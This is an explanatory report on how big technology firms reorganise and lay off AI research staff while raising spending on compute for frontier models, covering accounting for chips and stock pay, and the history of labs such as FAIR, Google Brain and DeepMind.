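# How technology firms reorganise AI research units while still paying for frontier models

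## How large firms organise and pay for AI research

Several of the largest technology firms do their own artificial intelligence (AI) research. Since the early 2020s they have repeatedly merged, cut and changed the leadership of their research groups, while their spending on computing has risen steeply. Alphabet (the parent of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp) and Microsoft are among the biggest spenders. Much of the money goes towards frontier models, which are at or near the highest general capability available at the time. Frontier investment is spending on the computing, data and people that these models need.

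A firm may dismiss researchers and order more chips in the same quarter. How these firms divide the work and account for each kind of spending partly explains why.

### Who builds a frontier model

A research unit is a group in a firm that mainly does AI research or builds new models, rather than running existing products. Its staff choose a model's design, assemble the training data and test ideas in small experiments. Then they commit to a large training run, in which software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until it predicts the data well. Afterwards they train the model further on particular skills and test it.

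An infrastructure group supplies compute, the processing capacity used to train and run models. It is responsible for chips, buildings, electricity and the networks that connect the chips, as well as the software that keeps a training run going when hardware fails. A product group runs an existing service, such as a search engine or a social network. Its staff release the finished model to users, find out where it fails, and bring in the revenue.

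Meta runs AI research and infrastructure under separate names. In Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026), finance chief Susan Li said the company expected to build products on models from Meta Superintelligence Labs, its research unit. Chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had recently announced Meta Compute, which handles infrastructure and makes long-term investments in chips and energy.

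Meta's advertising teams train large models, as well as its research units. In the last quarter of 2025 they doubled the number of GPUs (the chips that do most AI computing) they use to train GEM, a model that ranks ads. Li credited GEM and a related change with 3.5% more ad clicks on Facebook. A GPU used to improve ads earns money almost at once, while the same GPU in a research unit may earn nothing for years, so firms have to ration GPUs between the two. On a call with investors in July 2026, Alphabet's managers put frontier development first, then Search, YouTube and the cloud business, according to *Google (GOOG) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the call on the investors' site StatementDog.

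A research unit's place in the hierarchy affects its access to chips. A research head who reports to the chief executive can ask for them directly, while one inside a product group probably has to ask a manager whose target is this year's revenue.

### What a reorganisation can combine

A reorganisation changes who works in a unit, who leads it or who it reports to, whether or not anyone loses a job. Firms usually announce several of these changes at once, and their effects on cost are quite different.

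Dismissing staff saves pay, but the firm must first pay severance. In its second-quarter results, Meta (2026) recorded $1.18 billion of severance for cuts it had made in May, or roughly $150,000 for each of the about 8,000 people affected. Meta still counted most of them as employees at the end of June, so headcount figures lag behind the announcement. Closing a vacancy saves only pay the firm had planned to spend, and no one leaves, so a total that combines closed vacancies with dismissals overstates how many people leave.

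Reassignment means moving employees to other work inside the firm instead of dismissing them. The firm's total payroll hardly changes, but the cost moves from one group to another. Reassignment can affect the research as much as dismissal, since the project loses its people either way.

Consolidation puts several research or model-building teams under one leader and need not cut any jobs. Its main saving may be in compute, because two teams that each train a large model need chips for two large runs, while a merged team can settle on one. A new leader can also change which projects get chips before any staff join or leave.

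Firms hire some people while cutting others. As well as hiring in the ordinary way, they use licence-and-hire deals, in which a firm licenses a start-up's technology and hires its key staff without buying the company. Managers often defend making cuts alongside costly hires by citing "talent density", meaning a high share of very strong staff in a small team. Zuckerberg made a version of this argument on the January call, saying that Meta was flattening its teams because a single very talented person could now finish projects that used to need a big team.

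### How pay and compute reach the accounts

Investors watch two measures of a firm's health, profit and free cash flow. Profit is revenue minus the costs that belong to the period. Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, the money spent on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Pay and compute affect the two measures differently.

Firms charge salaries against profit as employees earn them, and pay the cash at about the same time. Stock awards are promises of shares that vest, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. The firm normally values an award on the day it makes the promise and spreads that cost over the vesting period. An award worth $40 million that vests evenly over four years reduces profit by $10 million a year, even if the share price later doubles. An employee who leaves early usually forfeits the unvested shares,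 and the firm stops charging for them.

A firm that buys chips and buildings pays for them early but recognises the cost slowly through depreciation, which charges a share of an asset's cost against profit each year of its useful life. Suppose a firm buys $100 billion of servers and expects them to last five years. It spends $100 billion in cash now, but the purchase reduces its profit by only $20 billion a year. Rent for compute is an operating cost, so it affects cash and profit much more like a salary does. The table compares this purchase with other ways of spending $100 billion over five years, leaving out tax, interest and the landlord's margin.

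| Invented case | Cash paid in year 1 | Taken from profit in year 1 | Taken from profit over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers bought outright | $100bn | $20bn | $100bn |
| Servers rented at $20bn a year | $20bn | $20bn | $100bn |
| Salaries of $20bn a year | $20bn | $20bn | $100bn |
| Stock awards vesting over five years | almost none | $20bn | $100bn |

Suppose the firm buys another $100 billion of servers every year. Depreciation is $20 billion in the first year, $40 billion in the second, and reaches $100 billion only in the fifth. If purchases keep growing, depreciation stays below spending, so profit looks much better than cash flow during a building boom.

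In the second quarter of 2026, Meta paid $30.1 billion for property and equipment, but its depreciation and amortisation (the same charge for intangible assets) came to $6.4 billion. It made an operating profit of $18.8 billion but had less than $0.8 billion of free cash flow. The charge is catching up, though, and was 46% higher than a year earlier.

Stock pay distorts the picture in the opposite direction. In its results for 2025, Meta (2026) charged $20.4 billion of stock-based pay against profit, more than the $18.6 billion it charged for depreciation and amortisation. Yet it spent far more cash on buildings and machines than on stock awards, with capital expenditure of $72.2 billion that year. Free cash flow somewhat understates the cost of stock pay, because it excludes the $18.4 billion Meta spent on taxes when it settled employees' awards, which the company lists under financing.

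The annual charge against profit depends on how long the assets last. Over six years, the hypothetical servers would reduce profit by $16.7 billion a year instead of $20 billion. According to the earnings call quoted in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 and generally have useful lives of six years, while its data centres have useful lives of seven to 40 years. These lives are estimates, and if better chips make the old ones worthless after four years, the firm has to deduct the remaining cost from profit early.

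Lengthening an asset's estimated life can move spending out of the capital budget. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Microsoft was extending the assumed life of its data-centre buildings from 15 to 25 years, and that its expected capital expenditure for 2026 would drop from $190 billion to $175 billion with no change in actual spending. Under lease accounting rules, a finance lease, which resembles a purchase on credit, counts as capital expenditure, while an operating lease, which is ordinary rent, does not. One test for a finance lease is whether it covers the major part of the asset's life, which firms commonly take to mean three-quarters. A 15-year lease covers all of a 15-year life but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the longer estimate can make it an operating lease. CFO Dive quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, as expecting "a minimal benefit" to operating income from the change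 in the following fiscal year.

### The scale in 2025 and 2026

Capital expenditure by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft totalled about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). They plan to spend between $720 billion and $740 billion in 2026, about 75 to 80% more. At the end of October, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, gave much the same figures for each firm and also listed up to $88 billion for SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. Fitzgerald's record of the firms' guidance shows that the plans grew during the year.

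| Firm | Plan for 2026, as of January | As of July | As of October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200bn | $220bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | over $140bn (estimate) | $175bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $115–135bn | $130–145bn | $135–145bn |

Microsoft's last reduction, of $5 billion, happened because other companies delivered capacity late, so it does not indicate that Microsoft wants to spend less. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects a significant increase.

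Amazon plans the most capital expenditure, but the least relative to its revenue. The research firm CreditSights estimated in February that capital expenditure in 2026 would equal 54% of revenue at Meta, 47% at Microsoft, 46% at Alphabet and 25% at Amazon, as Silicon Canals reported. Free cash flow has fallen as a result. By Fitzgerald's figures, the four firms' combined total was $62 billion in the year to September 2026, down from $209 billion a year before, and in the latest quarter only Microsoft's was positive.

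These totals are a rough guide to frontier investment. They overstate it by including equipment that serves other purposes. Most of Amazon's spending, for example, is for its cloud business, whose customers run all sorts of software. But the totals also leave out researchers' pay and much rented compute. The firms also count differently. Microsoft's capital expenditure was $45.2 billion in the quarter to September 2026 but only $39.4 billion in cash, according to 凤凰网's *Azure业务猛增48%，微软发布“炸裂”业绩* (2026), a Chinese report on the results. The larger figure includes finance leases, which Microsoft pays off over time. Meta's income statement includes the costs of Superintelligence Labs only in company-wide totals, so outsiders can't work out from the published figures what the unit costs or what reorganising it saves.

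### One profit, two claims on it

In January, Meta said infrastructure would be the largest source of growth in its 2026 expenses, followed by pay, particularly for technical staff. It also said it expected a higher operating profit than in 2025, and it repeated that forecast in July. To meet the forecast, Meta has to offset any extra depreciation or rent with higher revenue or lower costs elsewhere.

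The effect of a cut depends heavily on how the cost is accounted for. Suppose managers at the invented firm want to improve this year's figures by $10 billion. Cancelling $10 billion of servers adds the full amount to free cash flow but only about $2 billion to profit. Reducing the year's charge for stock awards by $10 billion adds the full amount to profit but almost nothing to free cash flow. Cutting $10 billion of salaries improves both once severance has been paid, and so would cutting rented compute, if the contracts allowed it.

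Large firms can cut payroll at short notice more easily than they can cut spending on data centres. A firm can dismiss an American engineer within months, but it can't easily back out of a data centre that it has agreed to lease from 2028. At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for infrastructure, energy and other supplies, plus $152 billion of leases yet to begin and other obligations. Microsoft had $329 billion of leases that had not yet started, mostly for data centres, according to the investing newsletter techstock01, in *Microsoft*. These commitments don't prove that any particular firm cut staff to pay for chips.

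Falling profit alone is weak evidence of such a squeeze. Meta's operating profit fell 37% to $13.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026). But the quarter included a $9.9 billion charge for a settlement with American state attorneys general, and without it operating profit would have risen to $22.9 billion, according to figures in *Meta 2026 财年第三财季归母净利润 98.6 亿美元* (杨, 2026).

A firm that cuts researchers to pay for compute loses people who know how to use it, and compute is worth little without them. If the invented firm employs 1,000 researchers at $2 million a year each, their pay comes to $2 billion, a tenth of the yearly depreciation on its servers. They cover that cost if they get 10% more useful work out of the servers than a cheaper team would. Dismissing all of them would save enough each year to cover about five weeks of depreciation, but it would leave $100 billion of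 machines with nobody to plan the next training run.

That arithmetic supports very high pay for people who clearly improve training runs. The case is much weaker for researchers whose work may take ten years to prove useful, or whose contribution managers can't measure. The number of people needed for a given amount of compute may also be falling. Li said in January that output per engineer at Meta had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding with AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. This is the company's own figure and covers only engineers. Whether research speeds up by as much is harder to measure.

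## Research institutes inside technology firms, 2011 to 2022

Between 2011 and 2014, Google and Facebook (which renamed itself Meta in 2021) took on groups of researchers, though it was not obvious when their work would make money. The firms let them choose most of their own problems and publish most of their findings. It is a little odd that two of the country's most successful firms took up this kind of research, since many large American companies had spent the previous thirty years giving it up.

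### Three laboratories

Google Brain began in 2011 as a side project in Google X, the company's division for long-shot ideas. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor, worked on it with the Google engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado. They wanted to know what much larger neural networks could do. A neural network is a program that learns from examples by adjusting the strengths of many simple connections. In 2012 the group trained one on ten million still images from YouTube, using 16,000 processor cores. Nobody had labelled the images, yet one unit in the network began responding to cats' faces. In 2013 Google hired Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who kept his post at the University of Toronto.

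Facebook AI Research (FAIR) came out of a review in which Facebook's managers asked what the company would need for its next ten or twenty years, according to Popular Science's *Inside Facebook's artificial intelligence lab*. They recruited Yann LeCun of New York University, who had invented a type of neural network that works well on images. AFP reported the appointment on 9 December 2013 in *Facebook joins NYU in artificial intelligence lab*, and LeCun was to start in January. He later recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had offered him "carte blanche" to build the best AI lab in the world. LeCun thought top researchers would join only if the lab offered ambitious long-term goals, some freedom in their work and a great deal of openness about results.

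LeCun had already worked in a corporate research lab, having joined Bell Labs, the telephone company's research arm, in 1988. He brought two researchers he had worked with in those years, Léon Bottou and Vladimir Vapnik, to FAIR. FAIR was still small in 2015, with about 30 scientists and 15 engineers in New York, California and Paris.

Many of the researchers kept their university posts. Facebook (2018) listed seven senior researchers besides LeCun who split their time between FAIR and a university, and compared them to professors of medicine or law who also practise. The company promised researchers "the freedom to control their own agenda". Other teams were responsible for shipping products. One, Language Technology, ran the translation service that 330 million people were using by 2015. The team worked with FAIR but developed and released its own software.

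DeepMind, by contrast, was already a company in London, whose founders wanted to build general-purpose AI. Google bought it in January 2014, after DeepMind's talks with Facebook had reportedly ended the year before. Press reports put the price between $400 million and $650 million, and even the higher figure was less than four days of Google's revenue that year. Smith, writing for the news site Sifted, describes a unit that ran largely independently for years, with Google's money and hardware and the freedom to do speculative work. That work covered robotics, safety, protein folding and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward.

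### What the owners got

The most immediate benefit was probably recruitment. Zuckerberg went to NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, to persuade researchers to join FAIR, according to Meta's account on the laboratory's tenth anniversary. Academics build careers on publications, so a firm that forbids publishing has to pay more or accept weaker applicants. The joint posts also gave Facebook early contact with students. By 2018 it had expanded one doctoral programme in Paris from 15 places to 40 and was giving millions of dollars to the universities it had hired from.

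Google and Facebook also gave away software. Google released TensorFlow, its library for building neural networks, in 2015. Facebook's lab, FAIR, had been improving an older library, Torch, with researchers at Twitter and DeepMind. In 2017 it released PyTorch, which became one of the standard tools of the field. A firm loses little by giving away such a tool, since it earns its money elsewhere. Outsiders find bugs and write extensions, and many new recruits already know how to use it.

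Some of the research went into products quickly. In 2014 FAIR published DeepFace, a face-recognition system with more than 97% accuracy, and within about a year Facebook was using it to tag photos automatically. LeCun said that an idea that worked could reach 1.5 billion people within a month.

Google Translate needed engineers as well as scientists. *The Changing Structure of American Innovation* (Arora and Belenzon, 2023) describes how software engineers rewrote the scientists' code in TensorFlow, hardware engineers adapted chips that Google had built for neural networks, and database engineers handled the enormous quantity of text. Universities and most start-ups would struggle to put all those people on one problem.

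### DeepMind's failed bid for independence

DeepMind's managers negotiated with Google for a legal guarantee of the freedom they had in practice. Alphabet called off the talks in late April 2021, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021). DeepMind's proposals had included a partial spin-out and a legal structure like those used by non-profit groups. The founders reportedly thought that no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. They ended up with an ethics board, staffed mostly by Google executives, to review DeepMind's work.

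Alphabet probably refused to give DeepMind legal independence because it had paid for seven years of research and stood to lose control of the results just as they were becoming valuable. DeepMind therefore remained autonomous only at Alphabet's discretion, and in 2023 Alphabet merged it with Google Brain.

### Why American firms had left science

The economists Ashish Arora, Sharon Belenzon, Andrea Patacconi and Jungkyu Suh have studied the decline of corporate science for years. Summarising that work and related studies, Arora and Belenzon place the heyday of the corporate laboratory between the 1930s and the 1980s. Their data show firms that kept inventing while doing less and less science.

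| Measure, American firms | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers relative to sales (1980 = 100) | 100 | about 50 in 2015 |
| Patents relative to sales (1980 = 100) | 100 | about 110 in 2015 |
| Renowned scientists employed, relative to sales (1985 = 100) | 100 | about 60 in 2015 |
| Basic and applied research as a share of business research and development | about 30% in 1985 | under 20% in 2015 |
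| Papers by scientists at the chemical firm DuPont | 749 in 1994 | 245 in 2015 |

The first three measures are divided by sales, so part of the fall in papers and scientists may reflect companies selling more. DuPont's figures are not divided by sales. Its papers fell by two-thirds, while its yearly patents more than doubled between 1994 and 2012.

Part of the explanation is that published research helps competitors. A firm gains when it uses its own science in its inventions and loses when rivals use it in theirs. Arora, Belenzon and Lia Sheer compared the two by counting how often patents cite corporate papers. In 1985 rivals' patents and a firm's own patents cited its papers at about the same rate. By 2015 both rates had risen, but the rivals' rate was roughly twice the firm's own. Citations are a crude measure of harm, since a rival may cite a paper and use it in a market where the firm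 that published it sells nothing. However, when patent protection for an invention weakened, the firm did less follow-on research in that line, which offers some further support for the explanation.

Universities and government also affected firms' reasons to run laboratories. Firms first built them where academic research lagged behind industry's needs, and had less reason to keep them once universities caught up. During the Cold War, a company that did the best research for the government could often expect the production contract without having to compete for it. Contracts awarded this way fell from nearly 60% of the relevant federal total in 1980 to about 30% by the mid-1990s. *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that patents now draw less on novel science and that the drop is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from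 research, especially in the physical sciences, though the correlation doesn't establish which caused the other.

Arora and Belenzon treat AI as an exception, a field where the corporate laboratory "still flourishes". In some ways it fits their account well. Google and Facebook dominated their markets, which gave them cash and some protection from imitators, as DuPont had in the age of nylon. The role of universities fits less well. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, came largely from academics, so the firms weren't making up for a lack of university science. But academics increasingly lacked computing power. Facebook offered students the machines for large-scale work, and in 2018 it announced that it was paying for ten servers for French public institutions.

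### Closures at Microsoft and Uber

Moshe Vardi, then editor-in-chief of Communications of the ACM, argued in an editorial about Microsoft that if a firm's dominance pays for its research, its laboratories should be in danger when the firm feels weak. He had worked at IBM Research, which turned towards the company's near-term business after heavy losses in the early 1990s, and he saw the same pattern at Bell Labs and Xerox's Palo Alto centre.

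Microsoft opened its Silicon Valley research laboratory in August 2001. *The Closing of MSR Silicon Valley* (2014), by the Computing Research Association (CRA), reports that researchers there learned on 18 September 2014 that it would close the next day. It was one of Microsoft's 12 laboratories, and its researchers worked mainly on distributed computing (software that runs across many machines at once) rather than AI.

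Accounts of its size differ. CRN's *Microsoft Lays Off 2,100 More Employees* put it at more than 75 researchers, citing the laboratory's website, while People Matters' *Microsoft lays off 2100, axes Silicon Valley research* reported that Microsoft had confirmed the loss of 50 jobs. Both numbers could be right if some staff moved elsewhere in the company, which is consistent with Vardi's statement that Microsoft had laid off most of the researchers. The website's list was also out of date. Commenters on *Goodbye MSR-SVC* (2014), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity, named people missing from the list and people who had already left.

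Harry Shum, the executive in charge of research, gave Microsoft's reasons for the closure in *Microsoft Open Letter to Academic Research Community*, after 28 computer scientists had protested. The company was cutting 18,000 jobs, about 14% of its workforce, as it moved towards mobile devices and cloud computing, and Shum said that every part of Microsoft had to take a share of the cuts. The closure removed about 5% of Microsoft's researchers, well below 14%, and left more than 1,000 people in the research division. Most of the company's cuts, however, fell on the phone business it had just bought from Nokia.

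Shum's letter gives reasons for cutting research jobs, but not for choosing this laboratory. The laboratory studied distributed computing, which underlies cloud computing, so its work was close to the new strategy. In *MSR Silicon Valley Systems Projects I Have Loved* (2014), the database researcher Peter Bailis called two of its systems for processing data across many machines "hugely influential". But one commenter on the theory blog suggested that too little of the laboratory's work had reached products, and complained that Microsoft had missed the boom in "big data" despite employing some of the best database researchers anywhere. Geography may also have mattered, because Microsoft said it was consolidating its American research in Redmond, New York and Boston. Vardi worried that by closing one site and dismissing strong performers along with everyone else, managers had taught the researchers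 who stayed that good work would not protect their jobs.

Uber set up AI Labs in 2016 and announced its closure on 18 May 2020, after the pandemic had cut the company's ride business by 80% in a month. Abril (2020), in *Uber's new plan*, reported that Uber cut 3,000 jobs that day after cutting 3,700 earlier in May, together a quarter of its workforce, with an expected saving of $1 billion a year. Chief executive Dara Khosrowshahi told staff that Uber would "refocus our efforts on our core", meaning rides and deliveries. Fox Business' *Uber cuts 3,000 more jobs, shuts 45 offices in coronavirus crunch* also reported the lab's closure.

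Uber closed its general research group when it did because of the pandemic, but it had lost $8.5 billion in 2019 and was already planning to cut costs. For the time being, it kept its self-driving unit, which was working towards a product, although that unit had lost $499 million in 2019, not counting certain expenses.

### Meta moves AI into its product divisions

Meta's reorganisation of 2 June 2022 was a different sort of change. Meta (2022) announced no job cuts, though Jerome Pesenti, who had led its AI organisation for four years and planned the change, was leaving. His organisation had combined research with teams that built AI for Meta's services. The company now divided it up:

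- The teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection joined product engineering.
- The augmented-reality team went to Reality Labs, the division that makes headsets.
- Responsible AI joined a group called Social Impact.
- FAIR became part of Reality Labs' research arm, with its mission of open, fundamental research unchanged.

Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that a central organisation had found it hard to integrate its work deeply into products. A central team could invent a method, but the product team sometimes could not manage the "last mile" of making it work in a real service. Axios' *Meta reorganization aims to decentralize Facebook's AI efforts* (2022) grouped Meta with Google and Microsoft, which also wanted to use AI throughout their companies.

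The reasoning is sensible if AI mainly improves existing services. An advertising team knows which errors cost money, and it can test a new model on live traffic. But product managers might neglect anything that wouldn't help within the year, so Bosworth required them to fund work that advanced the field as well as existing systems. He also asked Joelle Pineau, one of FAIR's leaders, to head a group that would assess AI progress across the company. As far as the announcement shows, neither measure gave FAIR a claim on the product groups' budgets or chips.

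The arrangement was awkward for building a frontier model, because a large training run needs many chips and specialists under one plan. ChatGPT appeared six months later. Meta's *Celebrating 10 Years of AI Innovation + the Future of AR/VR* defended FAIR's new home, arguing that glasses able to understand what their wearer sees and hears would need the sort of language models that FAIR could develop. By 2025, Meta was gathering its model-builders together again, along with FAIR.

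### Did the research pay?

One argument that FAIR earned back its cost is Facebook's scale. If each of FAIR's 45 staff in 2015 cost $1 million a year, a guess that excludes computing, the total of $45 million was about a quarter of one percent of Facebook's revenue. A very small improvement in advertising or in the time people spent on the site would have covered it. Facebook could send a better model to every user at almost no extra cost, while DuPont had to build factories before it could sell nylon. Competitors could read FAIR's papers but didn't have Facebook's users or data, so publishing probably hurt Facebook less than it would have hurt a chemical company.

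Facebook probably could not have saved the money by just reading everyone else's papers. Firms generally need people who do research themselves in order to recognise which outside results matter and get them working, and in the 2010s few such people would have joined a company that did not let them publish.

The evidence for large returns still consists mostly of successes that the owners chose to publicise. Meta concedes in its anniversary account that hundreds of ideas failed for every breakthrough. Outsiders cannot separate a laboratory's contribution from that of the product engineers, and neither Google nor Facebook published what its research earned. Uber's experience suggests that the returns depended heavily on having a large, profitable service ready to use the results.

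Google's best-known research result of the period shows how hard it is to calculate whether a research unit repaid its cost. In 2017 researchers from Google Brain and other Google teams published the transformer, a neural network design that processes all the words of a passage in parallel and learns which ones are relevant to each other. Google used it to improve Search and Translate, which may well have repaid the cost of Google Brain many times over. But the paper was public, and OpenAI, then a small laboratory in San Francisco, built its GPT models on the design. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which Google's managers soon treated as a threat to Search.

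## Layoffs and merged laboratories after ChatGPT, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, when the largest technology firms were already cutting costs. They had hired heavily during the pandemic because they expected people to keep shopping and working online as much as they had under lockdown, but revenue was falling short of those plans. Within months they were laying off thousands of people while announcing large commitments to generative AI (models that produce text, images or code). The accounts for 2023 give only limited support to the idea that the layoffs paid for the models.

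### Microsoft's two announcements

Satya Nadella (2023), in *Focusing on our short- and long-term opportunity*, told Microsoft's staff on 18 January that the company would cut 10,000 jobs by the end of March, a little under 5% of its workforce. He wrote that customers were cutting their software spending and that Microsoft had to bring its costs into line with its revenue. He also called AI "the next major wave of computing" and said that hiring would continue in "key strategic areas". The company took a charge of $1.2 billion for severance, changes to its hardware range and giving up office space. DW (2023) reported that Microsoft blamed "macroeconomic conditions and changing customer priorities" in its regulatory filing.

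Five days later Microsoft (2023) announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar investment" in OpenAI. *Microsoft announces major investment in artificial intelligence startup OpenAI* (O'Brien, 2023) describes it as the third stage of a partnership that began with $1 billion in 2019. Neither company gave the sum, which press reports put at $10 billion. Microsoft would build more supercomputers for OpenAI, use OpenAI's models in its own products and sell access to them through Azure, its cloud service. It would also remain OpenAI's only cloud provider, so part of the money would return to Microsoft as payment for computing. OpenAI (2023) said the investment would let it continue its "independent research".

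Microsoft did not link its 10,000 layoffs to OpenAI in either Nadella's memo or the filing, and it had little need for the savings because it held about $100 billion in cash and short-term investments. If each job cost $250,000 a year, which is a guess, the cuts would save $2.5 billion a year and take four years to cover the reported $10 billion investment in OpenAI.

Microsoft's layoffs and its deal with OpenAI were probably only loosely connected. Microsoft expected its slowest revenue growth in years, and managers who wanted to spend more on AI had to show investors some restraint elsewhere. Nadella came close to saying this when he wrote that Microsoft was moving capital and talent towards long-term growth while "divesting in other areas". The deal also gave Microsoft a frontier model without reorganising its own researchers, though the layoffs affected a small team working on the ethics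 of AI products.

### Cuts at Google and Meta

Google announced its layoffs on 20 January 2023, two days after Microsoft. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told staff in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future* that the company would cut about 12,000 roles, roughly 6% of its workforce, because it had hired "for a different economic reality". He linked the cuts to AI more openly than Nadella had, writing that "Being constrained in some areas allows us to bet big on others." Investors had been pressing Alphabet to curb its spending (Love, Alba and Bergen, 2023, *Google parent Alphabet is slashing 12,000 jobs*). Alphabet also closed Everyday Robots, a unit of more than 200 people building general-purpose helper robots, and moved some of its staff and technology into Google Research. When Pichai warned of further cuts a year later, Fortune (2024) compared his reasoning with Mark Zuckerberg's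 at Meta.

Meta had started earlier and cut much more deeply. On 9 November 2022, three weeks before ChatGPT appeared, Zuckerberg (2022) announced in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* that the company would lay off more than 11,000 people, about 13% of its workforce. He took the blame for assuming that the pandemic's surge in online shopping would last. His priorities included the AI that recommends posts, the advertising business and the metaverse, the company's project for shared virtual worlds. He did not mention chatbots, and he said that Meta could keep its advantage in infrastructure "while spending less".

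In March 2023 Mark Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 job cuts at Meta and closed 5,000 vacancies. By then he was calling AI "our single largest investment", as WHYY's *Facebook parent Meta slashes 10,000 jobs in its 'Year of Efficiency'* reported. He also said that many things had gone faster since the first round of layoffs. The two rounds together removed about 21,000 jobs, close to a quarter of the workforce of 87,000 that Fortune (2023) reported for September 2022.

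If the three firms had been cutting jobs to buy chips, their capital expenditure should have risen as their payrolls fell. The table gives the figures from their annual results. Microsoft's financial years end in June, and Meta's totals include finance lease payments.

| Firm | Jobs cut, November 2022 to March 2023 | Capital expenditure, 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 10,000 | $23.9bn | $28.1bn | $44.5bn |
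| Alphabet | 12,000 | $31.5bn | $32.3bn | $52.5bn |
| Meta | 21,000 | $32.0bn | $28.1bn | $39.2bn |

Only Microsoft's capital spending rose appreciably in 2023. Alphabet's barely moved, and Meta's fell by an eighth in the year after its deepest layoffs. These totals don't show changes in what the firms were buying, since Meta spent less on ordinary servers while ordering more for AI. Chips were also scarce that year. Still, the first wave of layoffs looks mostly like a correction of over-hiring. The savings raised the firms' profits, which made the much larger budgets of 2024 easier to defend.

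### Meta's product group and its protein team

On 27 February 2023, between Meta's two rounds of layoffs, Zuckerberg created a "top-level product group" for generative AI. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who had spent 16 years at Apple, was to lead it and report to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, according to Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that the group started with dozens of employees from teams across the company. Less than nine months earlier, Meta had broken up its central AI organisation and distributed the teams among its products. It now regrouped some of them because a chatbot depends more on one strong general model than on specialists in each service.

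FAIR, Meta's research laboratory, stayed outside the new group. It had released LLaMA, a family of language models, three days earlier. Meta now had people building large language models in both a laboratory and a product group, a division much like the one Google was about to end. The product group took over the next version, Llama 2, which came out in July 2023. Meanwhile, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who had both worked on LLaMA, left to found a rival, Mistral, in Paris. In January 2024 Zuckerberg moved FAIR into the same part of the company as Al-Dahle's group and said Meta would own about 350,000 Nvidia H100 chips by the end of the year.

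In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Meta had disbanded FAIR's protein team, about a dozen people, as part of the second round of layoffs, which Zuckerberg had announced in March. The team had run one of FAIR's best-known scientific projects. It had trained a language model on proteins' amino acid sequences and used it to predict the shapes into which proteins fold. The system, ESMFold, was less accurate than DeepMind's AlphaFold but much faster, and predicted more than 600 million structures in about two weeks on roughly 2,000 GPUs. *Science* published the work the same week that Zuckerberg announced the layoffs.

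Saving money can't have been Meta's main reason for dropping its protein research. A dozen researchers at $1 million a year each would have cost $12 million, in a year when Meta's capital expenditure was $28 billion. The team's demand for GPUs may have mattered more, as may the fact that no Meta product needed protein structures. Former members of the team founded EvolutionaryScale, which raised $142 million from investors in 2024. In 2025 it joined Biohub, the philanthropic research organisation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, funds with his wife, Priscilla Chan.

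Research had the best chance of surviving in these years if it improved a large general model or an existing service. Meta moved its language-model work closer to the chief product officer and cut its protein team. Google was more willing to keep scientific research. DeepMind kept AlphaFold, whose commercial use Alphabet had given to a separate drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs, and Google Research kept its work on quantum computing, health and climate. Alphabet closed its general-purpose robot unit, which had neither a product nor a close connection to language models. A small scientific group was probably safest where a powerful executive had built his reputation on such work, as Demis Hassabis had at DeepMind.

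### Why Google merged Brain and DeepMind

Google declared an internal "code red" after ChatGPT appeared. It already employed two of the strongest research groups in the field, Google Brain and DeepMind, but they were building rival models. Jeff Dean, who had co-founded Brain, described the overlap in a 2026 interview with Latent Space, a podcast on AI engineering. Brain had a large effort on language models, while other people in Brain and Google Research worked on multimodal models, which handle images and sound as well as text. DeepMind had its own language model, Chinchilla, and its own multimodal model, Flamingo.

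Brain also gave everyone a quota of computing. David Luan, who had worked at OpenAI before joining Google, thought this was where Google went wrong, because OpenAI put nearly everything into one bet. When the podcast's host put this view to Dean, he said that he would "somewhat agree". Dean had written a memo arguing that Google was being stupid to fragment its chips and its best people. He also mentioned the memo in The Transcript Desk, in *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*.

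Hassabis gave the same reason in an interview with Alyson Shontell, Fortune's editor-in-chief, saying that Google did not have enough compute for two frontier projects (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin*). Dean had told a Fortune conference in 2024 that the merger let Google "pool the compute" for one large effort (Goldman, 2024, *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean*). All of this comes from people who ran the merged unit, mostly after it had begun to do well, but the names and dates of the older models support their claim that the earlier work was duplicated.

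DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper allows a rough estimate of how much laboratories could gain by pooling their compute. The paper fitted a formula for how a language model's error falls with more training. Some of the error is permanent, because text is never wholly predictable. When model size and training data grow in balance, the rest shrinks roughly as *C*^−0.15, where *C* is the compute used. Doubling *C* multiplies this reducible error by 2^−0.15, or about 0.9. Two equal laboratories that put their chips into a single run could therefore expect about a tenth less reducible error than either would reach alone.

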